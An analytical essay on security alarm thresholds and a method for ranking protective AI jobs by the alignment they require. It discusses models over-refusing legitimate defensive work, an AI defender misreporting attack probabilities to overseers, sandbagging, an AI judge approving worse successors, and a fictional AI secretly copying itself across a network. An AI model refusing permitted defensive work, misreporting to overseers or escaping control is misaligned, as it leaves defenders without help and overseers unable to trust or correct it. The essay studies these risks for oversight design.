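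Anyone who sets up a system to detect and stop attacks has to choose whom it protects, from whom, and how much harm it may do to others. They often make these choices without noticing, by deciding how suspicious something must look before the system acts.

### The response threshold

Let A be the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack, C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a missed attack. Assume that acting stops a real attack completely. If the defender acts, its expected cost is (1 − A) × C_F, because it loses something only when the alarm is false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is A × C_M. Acting is therefore better when A × C_M is larger than (1 − A) × C_F, which rearranges to

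A > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

As an illustration, suppose that wrongly disconnecting an office laptop costs a hospital $200 in lost work, and leaving an intruder on one costs $50,000. Disconnecting the laptop has the lower expected cost when the chance of an intruder is above 200/50,200, or about 0.4%. The hospital should therefore disconnect it even if the alarm has only a 1 in 200 chance of being real.

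It is harder to decide when to disconnect a hospital ward. Suppose that wrongly disconnecting it causes $50,000 of disruption, plus a 1% chance that a patient dies because a monitor's warning arrives late. A missed attack would cost the hospital $1 million. The threshold for disconnecting the ward depends on which of these harms the hospital counts.

| What the hospital counts | C_F | C_M | Threshold |
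|---|---|---|---|
| Its own money | $50,000 | $1 million | 4.8% |
| Its own money, and $10 million for a patient's death | $150,000 | $1 million | 13% |
| Both of these, and $4 million of damage if the attack spreads to other hospitals | $150,000 | $5 million | 2.9% |

When an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a hospital that counts only its own money should disconnect the ward. If it also counts the risk that disconnecting will kill a patient, it should leave the ward connected, but if it counts the neighbouring hospitals too, it should disconnect. An attack could also kill patients, which would further lower the threshold for disconnecting. Engineers can estimate how often a monitor's warning would arrive late, but not how many dollars a life is worth or how much risk the patients on one ward should bear to protect people in another hospital.

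The total disruption also doesn't show how it is distributed among employees. If the defender treats logins from abroad as suspicious, it will lock out staff with family overseas far more often than their colleagues, even if the average disruption per employee is small.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital's computers record one million events a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

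People who overlook how rare attacks are will expect a much higher figure, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the share of attacks it catches. In this example, about 99% of the detector's alarms would be false even if it caught all ten malicious events. If it flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, about half its alarms would be real.

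A 1% chance is above the threshold for disconnecting a laptop but below all three thresholds for disconnecting a ward. The hospital could let the detector disconnect laptops by itself, but it would need better evidence before disconnecting a ward. To reach the 13% threshold, the hospital would have to cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 66.

Even for laptops, the formula can mislead, because it is applied to each alarm separately. A hospital that disconnected 1,000 laptops every day could hardly function, so the last disconnection would cost far more than $200. The formula would still put the total cost at $200,000 a day, well below the nearly $500,000 of damage prevented.

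*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same difficulty, that acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies of waiting before responding. The hospital could use the wait for a second check. If that check confirmed 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about nine real alarms and 50 false ones would remain. About 15% of the remaining alarms would then be real, which is above the 13% threshold for disconnecting the ward. The check would also give a real intruder more time, and an attacker who knew the thresholds could provoke false alarms.

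### Sony BMG's hidden software

These calculations assume that people agree on which events are malicious. In 2005 the security industry had to decide whether software from Sony BMG, one of the world's largest record companies, was malicious. The company had put a copy-protection program called XCP on 52 albums and sold more than 2.1 million of the CDs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*. When someone played one on a Windows computer, the program installed itself and used a rootkit, a method of hiding software from the computer's owner. The rootkit hid any file whose name began with certain characters, so other people's malicious programs could hide by using such names.

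Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, exposed the software on 31 October. Redmond magazine's *Security Industry Rocked by Sony Rootkit Fiasco* (2006) reports that one security company had already detected it but said nothing in public while talking to Sony. Symantec released a fix on 10 November, and two days later Microsoft announced that its tool would expose the hidden code. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute explained the delay by saying the industry hadn't been looking, because "It was legitimate software".

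Part of the failure was technical. Spyware researchers had seen traces of XCP months earlier but had not worked out where it came from, according to eWeek's *Security Vendors Clueless Over Rootkit Invasion*. But Schneier on Security's *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit* (2005) accused security companies of colluding with media companies against the customers they were supposed to protect, when initial estimates put the number of affected computers above half a million. Kaminsky (2006), in *Learning from Sony*, complained that the industry never addressed this concern.

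After 31 October everyone knew what the software did, so a better detector wouldn't have settled whether it was a threat. People could call it malicious based on its behaviour, since it hid from the owner and made the computer less safe, or they could look at its maker's purpose and say that a company was protecting its music. CIO's *Sony BMG Rootkit Scandal* notes that specialists later debated whether a program needs malicious intent to count as a rootkit.

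A simple rule against hidden software would have caught XCP, but also Symantec's Norton SystemWorks, which hid a folder from Windows so that users wouldn't delete their backup files by accident. Symantec changed the product in January 2006. An AI defender that removed XCP to help a computer's owner might also have exposed its supplier to a lawsuit under the American law against bypassing copy protection. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Perzanowski and Mulligan, 2007) urged Congress to exempt security research, and tools that remove harmful copy protection, from that law.

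### Stalkerware and government spyware

Stalkerware is software that someone secretly installs on another person's phone, often a partner's, to read their messages and track their movements. Some of it is sold openly for monitoring children or employees. Many security products used to give it only a mild warning, partly because it was a commercial product that someone with access to the phone had chosen to install. After pressure from campaigners, Kaspersky introduced a much clearer alert in 2019, and several security companies and charities founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware later that year.

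The person who bought the phone may be the abuser, so a defender that serves the owner could end up protecting the stalkerware. Detecting it correctly can also put the victim in danger, because an abuser who sees the software vanish may become violent. The threshold formula assumed that acting on a real attack costs nothing. If it costs C_A, the defender should act only when

A > C_F / (C_F + C_M − C_A)

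and if C_A is larger than C_M, it shouldn't act however certain it is. A victim who needs a week to find somewhere safe to live may be better off leaving the software in place until then. Only she is likely to know this, which is a good reason for a defender to warn her privately and let her decide.

Governments use similar tools. The Israeli company NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware to states and says it is for fighting crime and terrorism, but researchers have also found it on the phones of journalists and activists. An AI defending a phone can't tell whether a judge approved the surveillance. If it ignores government spyware, it leaves dissidents exposed, and criminals may copy whatever it has learned to ignore. If it reports all spyware, it will sometimes warn a murderer that the police are watching. Which policy people prefer depends largely on how much they trust the government in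 question.

### Telling security researchers from attackers

AI developers face a version of this problem every day. They want to help people who defend computers and refuse people who attack computers, but both groups ask how malicious software works.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from student teams who were defending live systems in an American competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or answered only vaguely in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, and zero for reading logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those claims from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%.

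The models dated from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The study also contained no requests from attackers, so it couldn't measure how many such requests the same caution would have stopped. There is also some reason to distrust claims of permission. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into thinking they were doing defensive work.

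Models were still refusing defensive work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours rather than days. In October, models helped the coding company OpenCode during an attack but began refusing when the investigation reached possibly malicious code, according to a Korean news report, SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*.

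Some of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests to its Fable 5 model. The company set them to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger than for any earlier model. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more ordinary coding work. This applies the response threshold, because when C_M is the harm from helping with a serious cyberattack, even a very small probability of one justifies a refusal. Anthropic also lowered C_F by sending blocked requests to an older model instead of leaving users without a response.

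Other errors were plain mistakes. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), an automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool Codex mistook ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft in July, and OpenAI withdrew that version within four days.

Developers' overall figures can understate how often safeguards wrongly stop defenders' work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written when GPT-5.2 was the fallback model, predicts that the safeguards will affect a very small portion of traffic. If 1% of requests are for security work, safeguards that wrongly stop one in ten of those affect only 0.1% of all requests.

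People can appeal by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* aims to answer applications for defensive work within two days, and rejected applicants can try again after seven. Approved users may still be wrongly blocked, which they can report on a form, according to an email that Anthropic (2026) sent to a customer in September. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer complains that Claude stopped while he was fixing his own product, and objects to handing over a passport and waiting days for permission. A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work, but OpenCode's attackers attacked continuously for 48 hours. A hospital would have to apply before an attack, or keep its own model ready, as Hugging Face now recommends.

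Approval rules also contain political judgments. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the abilities on or use them for something else. People who trust their police may object that this slows down legitimate defenders, while people who fear government spyware may find it too lenient.

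### Following rules or using discretion

People disagree about how much of this judgment an AI defender would have to exercise. On one view, it would need very little, because the hospital's managers can choose C_F and C_M, publish the thresholds and require a person to approve anything outside them. The AI then only has to follow instructions. Anthropic has written such rules for Fable 5's classifiers, which sort cyber requests into four categories. The rules class incident response as harmless and forbid help with developing spyware and stalkerware. Someone who thinks a rule is unfair can argue with the people who wrote it, and engineers can replay old cases to see whether the AI follows it.

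The opposing view is that speed and unfamiliar cases leave the AI with real discretion. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini (2026) that speed would be key to defence against AI agents. A defender with seconds to act can't wait for a committee. XCP was an unfamiliar case, since no one had written a rule for a record company's rootkit before it appeared. Even Anthropic's detailed categories leave much to context, such as who is running a penetration test and with whose permission.

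Written thresholds also leave the AI to estimate A, the chance of attack. If the hospital has set the ward's threshold at 13%, a defender that wants the ward to stay connected can report 10% when its actual estimate is 16%. Overseers would struggle to prove the report wrong, because a hostile defender might need to misstate only one estimate. Among 100 alarms rated at 10%, overseers would expect about ten real attacks, but anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable.

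The first view is right about jobs in which people can settle the hard questions beforehand and later check the facts the AI relied on. Examples include installing approved patches, blocking files that match known malicious programs, and disconnecting office laptops up to an hourly limit. In these jobs, an overseer mainly needs evidence that the AI follows the rules, including when nobody is watching.

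An AI has to use discretion when it investigates staff, watches a city for attackers, decides during an attack whether to disconnect a hospital ward, or judges software that behaves harmfully but comes from a respectable maker. Ranking alerts is an intermediate case, because people can write down what counts as severe but usually see only the cases the AI ranks near the top.

For discretionary jobs, overseers need evidence of how the AI weighs people's interests in situations nobody described to it. Better alignment helps only if the overseers' own intentions are acceptable. A defender perfectly aligned with Tarnbrook's managers might lock out the technician and delete her evidence because the managers would want that. Patients would be safer if someone outside the company could review the decision.

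## Ranking protective jobs by the alignment they require

Installing an approved patch and deciding during an attack whether to disconnect a hospital ward are both defensive jobs, but the second needs much stronger alignment. Overseers can roughly rank such jobs by scoring each on five properties: reach, reversibility, checkability, exposure to hostile input, and reliance.

### A scoring method

Each property has three levels. A higher level means that the job needs more alignment.

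| Property | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine or a few people | One organisation or thousands of people | Many organisations or millions of people |
| Reversibility | People can undo nearly all the harm within a day | People can undo most of it, slowly or at high cost | People can't undo most of it |
| Checkability | A check would catch nearly every harmful output before use, even if the AI had tried to hide the fault | A check would catch most accidental faults but could miss hidden ones | Nobody could check in time, or only by repeating the work |
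| Exposure | People choose everything the AI reads | Strangers write some of it | Opponents write much of it |
| Reliance | Other protections are as strong as before | People have weakened some of them | Little else would stop the harm |

Overseers should score a job together with the access and checks that come with it. Writing patches for engineers to review is a different job from writing patches that install themselves, even if the AI does the same work in both.

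Adding up the five levels seems the obvious next step, but the total can put jobs in the wrong order. Suppose one AI writes detection rules for a million computers. A bad rule costs $1,000 on each computer, people can repair 90% of the damage within a day, and their checks miss nine bad rules in ten. The expected harm from a bad rule is

1,000,000 × $1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = $90 million

A second AI manages the settings on 1,000 computers. A bad setting also costs $1,000 on each, but people can repair only half the damage and their checks miss three bad settings in ten:

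1,000 × $1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = $150,000

The first job is at level 3 for reach and checkability. If it is at level 1 for everything else, its total is 9. The second job is at level 2 for everything, so its total is 10. The second job therefore looks more demanding, although a bad output in the first would do 600 times as much harm.

Adding the levels doesn't work, because some steps up multiply the harm by much more than others. Going from one hospital to a thousand multiplies it by about a thousand, but in the earlier example of a silent AI, cutting a hospital's old defences raised the risk of a breach only fourfold, from 10% to 40%. A very good check can also cancel a high level elsewhere, since the number of people a bad output could reach hardly matters if someone always catches it before use.

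The following rules avoid these problems.

1. If reliance is at level 1, score only the harm from bad actions, because a silent AI leaves people no worse off than before. Otherwise, score bad actions and silence separately and use the higher result.
2. The requirement is low if checkability is at level 1, or if reach and reversibility are both at level 1.
3. In all other cases, it is moderate if checkability is at level 2 and high if checkability is at level 3.
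4. Raise a moderate or high requirement by one grade if at least two of the other four properties are at level 3.

Under these rules, writing the detection rules has a high requirement and managing the settings has a moderate one.

A low requirement means overseers could reasonably use a system whose motives they distrust. For a moderate one, they need some evidence that serious sabotage is unlikely. For a high one, they need evidence of how the system behaves when it could do harm unnoticed. For a very high one, they need strong evidence that the system is not waiting for an opportunity to do harm. The auditors who looked for sandbagging models could not reliably provide that evidence.

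### Scores for twelve jobs

The scores below are our own judgment, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. The checkability scores draw on the evidence about bug reports, patches, proofs and vaccine trials. The exposure scores draw on the attacks against AI agents, and the reach and reversibility scores draw partly on the CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Kaseya incidents.

| Job | Reach | Reversibility | Checkability | Exposure | Reliance | Alignment requirement |
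|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit research in a sealed laboratory (offence-capable) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low |
| Reporting flaws with inputs that reproduce them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Low |
| Designing air filters or protective equipment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Low |
| Translating code to a memory-safe language, with proofs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |
| Writing patches that engineers review | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Moderate |
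| Designing vaccines, with full trials and a gradual rollout | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Moderate |
| Sorting security alerts for analysts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Moderate |
| Live penetration testing without approval of each step (offence-capable) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | High |
| Autonomous incident response in one company | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | High |
| Watching for new pathogens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | High |
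| Judging whether other AI systems are safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Very high |
| Protecting a national network | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Very high |

The code translation, the vaccine design and the penetration test each total 10, yet their alignment requirements are low, moderate and high respectively. The two offence-capable jobs also rank far apart. Exploit research has a low requirement only if the laboratory's isolation holds, and the Hugging Face intrusion showed that it may not. An AI that escaped with a working exploit could reach many organisations and do permanent harm with nobody checking its actions, so the requirement would then be very high.

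Changing one disputed score can move a job far up or down the ranking. Watching for new pathogens has a high alignment requirement because a missed outbreak could kill people in many countries, and health agencies might cut other monitoring once they had the AI. If hospitals and laboratories kept watching as carefully as before, reliance would be at level 1 and only false alarms would count. The requirement would then fall to low, because a laboratory can retest the sample before anyone acts on an alarm.

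### A low case: translating code with proofs

Suppose an AI translates a program that manages prescriptions in a thousand hospitals. The AI works on an isolated copy, and only the new code and its proof leave the machine. Engineers have written a specification of who may change a prescription and how people log in.

Reach is level 3 because a hidden password would work at every hospital that used the program. Reversibility is level 2 because the hospitals could go back to the old program but would have to find and correct any altered prescriptions. Exposure is level 2 because the old program probably includes code written by strangers. Reliance is level 2 because the hospitals will eventually retire the old program.

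All this matters much less than the proof check. Code with a secret password would let in someone the specification excludes, so it could have no valid proof and the proof checker would reject it. The job is therefore at level 1 for checkability, as long as the proof checker and the compiler work.

Without the proof, the requirement would be moderate, because a reviewer might miss a secret password. If the AI also wrote a specification too long for anyone to read, checkability would be at level 3 and the requirement would be high.

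### A middle case: sorting alerts

Tarnbrook Diagnostics, the fictional laboratory company, could have its AI rank security alerts while analysts decide how to respond. The main danger is that the AI ranks a real attack low.

Tarnbrook's analysts can check for this by investigating a random 5% of the low-ranked alerts. If an attack produces 20 alerts and the AI ranks them all low, the analysts have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If the attack produces only one alert, the chance is 5%. The check is therefore likely to reveal an AI that hides attacks habitually but unlikely to catch a single well-chosen omission, so checkability is at level 2. Intruders write much of what the AI reads, so exposure is at level 3. Reach, reversibility and reliance are all at level 2, because one missed attack could affect the whole company, repairs would be expensive, and the analysts no longer read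 every alert. Overall, the job's alignment requirement is moderate.

If Tarnbrook lets the AI disconnect any computer without approval, analysts learn of a bad decision only after the AI has carried it out. Checkability then moves to level 3, and the requirement becomes high. All five scores now match those for autonomous incident response, although people at Tarnbrook may still think of the system as the one that sorts alerts.

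The job's ranking can change again even if the software doesn't. If the analysts see that the AI handles most attacks on its own, they may stop investigating low-ranked alerts, and the company may not replace those who resign. Reliance would then reach level 3. Two of the other properties, reliance and exposure, would now be extreme, so the alignment requirement would become very high.

Tarnbrook could instead let the AI disconnect only a few office laptops an hour, which staff can reconnect in minutes. Reach and reversibility would then be at level 1 for bad actions, so the alignment requirement for those would be low. The AI could still hide an attack by staying silent, and the requirement for silence would remain moderate as long as the analysts kept checking their sample. The requirement for the whole job would therefore be moderate, as it was before the AI could disconnect anything.

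### A high case: judging other AI systems

An AI that judges whether a new model is safe needs very strong alignment, even though it may need no privileged access. It reads transcripts of the model's behaviour and perhaps measurements of its internal activity, then writes a report.

Suppose a developer releases the model based on the report's finding that it is safe. Millions of people may use it, and if it is misaligned it may do permanent harm before anyone finds out, so reach and reversibility are both at level 3. Checkability is also at level 3, because the developer wants an AI judge partly for questions that its own staff can't answer. Exposure is at level 3 because the model under test produces most of what the judge reads and may be trying to pass the test. Reliance is at level 2 if human testers also examine the model, and level 3 if only the judge does.

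An AI judge needs far less alignment to report faults that engineers can check. If it reports that a model lies in a particular situation and supplies the prompt, engineers can try the prompt themselves. A report that the model has no hidden aims is harder to check. A developer that doesn't fully trust its AI judge could therefore use it to find faults but give its favourable verdicts very little weight.

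### Published orderings

The high-impact tasks in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* range from better cyber defence to managing a large part of the economy and the military through drones and factory robots. Martin gives them as examples and doesn't rank them by the alignment they need, although he links the easier tasks with simpler training feedback.

One of his tasks is to predict the long-term consequences of political and corporate decisions. Martin gives an example that suggests this is no safer than controlling drones. An imaginary assistant called Helper always tells the truth when someone can check its answer. When a user asks whether an economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which human experts can't work out, Helper gives the answer its overseer would prefer. Nobody could have predicted this from its record on checkable questions. If governments based major decisions on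 such predictions, reach, reversibility and checkability would all be at level 3, and the alignment requirement would be very high.

Martin also lists vaccines that spread from person to person. An ordinary vaccine has a moderate alignment requirement in the table, partly because health agencies can stop giving it if they find a problem. They couldn't stop one that spread by itself, so its reach would rise to level 3 and its requirement to high.

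A later essay, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), arranges defensive AIs by power into five roles, modelled on a private security company, the police, the army, the secret services and a sovereign. The security company AI could defend little beyond its clients' own computers, while the sovereign AI could do anything the constitution allowed. The essay argues that alignment matters more as the AI's power grows. Legal power is a fair guide to an AI's reach, but not to how easily people can check its work. A security company's AI that works unsupervised could need more alignment than a police AI that only prepares evidence for officers to verify.

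Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to ranking jobs by whether people can check them. In its essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring to AIs means letting them do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. People could also defer on only some tasks, and according to the essay this is likely to be important well before anyone defers completely. For example, humans could keep making the strategic choices until AIs were good enough to make them.

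According to the essay, AI companies will probably succeed in making AIs follow instructions on fairly short tasks that people can verify, because customers will pay for this. Commercial pressure is less likely to produce the alignment needed for work that is very hard to check, continues for the equivalent of years without human correction, or depends on value judgments. One example is an AI that lobbies a government while a rival AI uses extremely effective persuasion on the same officials. Someone has to decide how persuasive the first AI may be, and testing can't settle that question.

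Task length is worth adding to the five properties, because an AI's aims could drift over years of work even if they were good at the start. The scoring method covers this only indirectly, through checkability. Redwood Research also mostly assumes that someone has already ruled out AIs that secretly work against their overseers. Its optimism about short, checkable work therefore applies to honest systems, whereas a low requirement in the table is meant to hold even for a hostile one.

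The essay suggests that the first AIs people defer to might not need perfect alignment, because good enough systems would improve the alignment of their successors. It expresses fair confidence that something like this can happen, but leaves open how hard it is to reach that starting level of alignment. The argument does little to justify weaker alignment in AIs that judge other AIs, because a judge with poor aims could approve a successor with worse ones.

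AI companies' policies rank uses mainly by access and reliance. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and deceive people. The concern is sabotage that would permanently raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. It may later apply to systems in government.

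The threshold doesn't depend on whether the work is offensive or defensive. The policy has separate thresholds for helping people make chemical and biological weapons, where the main concern is stopping people from misusing or stealing the model. Developers therefore need safeguards against users when a model has dangerous knowledge, and evidence about the AI itself when people give it access and rely on it.

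At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Early on, the argument could rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, developers would probably need evidence that the systems have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic wants a higher standard for AI that can automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, partly because AI systems may by then have produced much of the safety evidence and could have manipulated it.

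These are recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the sabotage threshold, Anthropic itself commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. The policy has changed since April. Anthropic mentions no change to this threshold in its summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains access. OpenAI employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. The same model can therefore need different levels of assurance at different stages, much as alert sorting did when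 Tarnbrook stopped requiring approval.

The company has also become less willing to depend on isolation alone. It directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape from its research systems, which is offence-capable work with a protective aim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before certain kinds of advanced training runs continue. The low alignment requirement for exploit research is justified only in a laboratory that passes tests like these.

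### Whether the low-ranked jobs are too weak to matter

People who worry about very capable attackers may reply that the low-ranked jobs are safe to hand over only because they achieve so little. Yudkowsky makes this argument in a passage that Critch (2022) quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He says "There are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that nothing an AI could do would be both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop another AI from destroying the world a year later.

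In their essay, otto.barten and Martin give another reason for concern, which they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough to take over the world, good defences everywhere else won't help. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether such an area exists and how capable an attacker would have to be to win in it.

The value of partial defences depends heavily on how likely a hostile AI is to win in the areas they leave uncovered. Suppose the AI could win in any of five areas and has an independent 10% chance in each. It then has about a 41% chance of winning in at least one. If protective jobs that require little alignment cut its chance to 1% in four of the areas and do nothing for the fifth, the total falls to about 14%. But if the AI has a 90% chance in the fifth area, the same work only reduces the total from about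 93% to 90%.

Critch agrees that a single act powerful enough to make the world safe would be dangerous, but replies that many institutions could each contribute part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and adds a network of devices for physically shutting down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If several countries and companies each built a part, nobody would need to give one AI or one laboratory the power to do it all.

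In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky objects that the proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He asks who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter points out that a system for detecting rogue AI would have to read a great deal of outside data and accept frequent updates, so a very capable attacker could probably hack it. A third argues that engineers can already build simple, effectively unhackable machines with fixed code, backup computers and very few connections.

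The immune system therefore combines jobs from opposite ends of the table. Making software and hardware more secure can be checkable work that needs little alignment. Finding and shutting down rogue AI across the world would need at least as much alignment as protecting a national network. Critch's reply shows that small contributions can add up, but not that the checkable ones would be enough.

A similar problem affects a story by otto.barten and Martin in which several imperfect layers of defence stop a takeover. An AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests and secretly copies itself across a company's network. Security monitors detect unusual traffic, another system detects unusual computer use, and AI advisers help people plan a response. Monitoring and advice therefore save the company, and both are among the jobs that need stronger alignment.

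Some low-ranked jobs can still produce effective defences. An air filter or a proven program can protect people against a capable attacker without any AI running at the time. Seth Herd, commenting on the same essay, thinks better defences would not hold against a truly superhuman AI but could improve safety for months or years. That is a good reason to hand over the checkable jobs first, but it would be a mistake to count on them to stop every attacker.

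### One model with many jobs

Giving each job its own requirement may also seem pointless if companies use one model for all of them, because the most demanding job would then set the standard. On this view, a model that writes patches, sorts alerts and defends the national network has to be aligned enough to defend the national network.

This would be right if people had to accept or reject all the jobs together, but they can usually choose among them. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that its model is hostile. Using the model to write patches would gain the hospital $200,000, but a hostile model could do $1 million of harm despite review. Using it for incident response would gain $1 million, but a hostile model could do $90 million of harm.

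| Job | Gain | Expected harm | Worth handing over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing patches | $200,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Incident response | $1 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Both | $1.2 million | $1.82 million | No |

The hospital should use the model for patches and find another way to respond to attacks. A copy that can only submit patches for review can't disconnect a ward, even if another hospital lets an identical copy do so. OpenAI's three stages work on the same principle, since the company can test a model in isolation before trusting it with internal systems.

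The objection is much stronger when one job serves as the check on another. Checkability for the AI's patches is at level 2 when engineers review them, but it moves to level 3 if they leave the review to a second copy of the same AI, which might approve sabotage by the first. The requirement for writing patches then becomes high. The same happens if one model translates a program and writes the specification for its proof, or sorts alerts and writes the summaries that analysts use to check its sorting. Overseers should score such combinations as a single job.

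Using different models would help, and some developers now offer specialised ones. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November 2026 as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". But if OpenAI built it from GPT-6, as its name suggests, the two models could share any aims acquired before OpenAI specialised one of them. A cybersecurity model could also do anything from reporting flaws to protecting a national network, so buyers would still have to score each job.

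Companies may also be tempted to promote a model that has done well in a less demanding job. As with Jia Tan's contributions to XZ Utils, two years of good patches would be better evidence of the model's skill than of its motives, especially if it expected the engineers to give it control of the network later.
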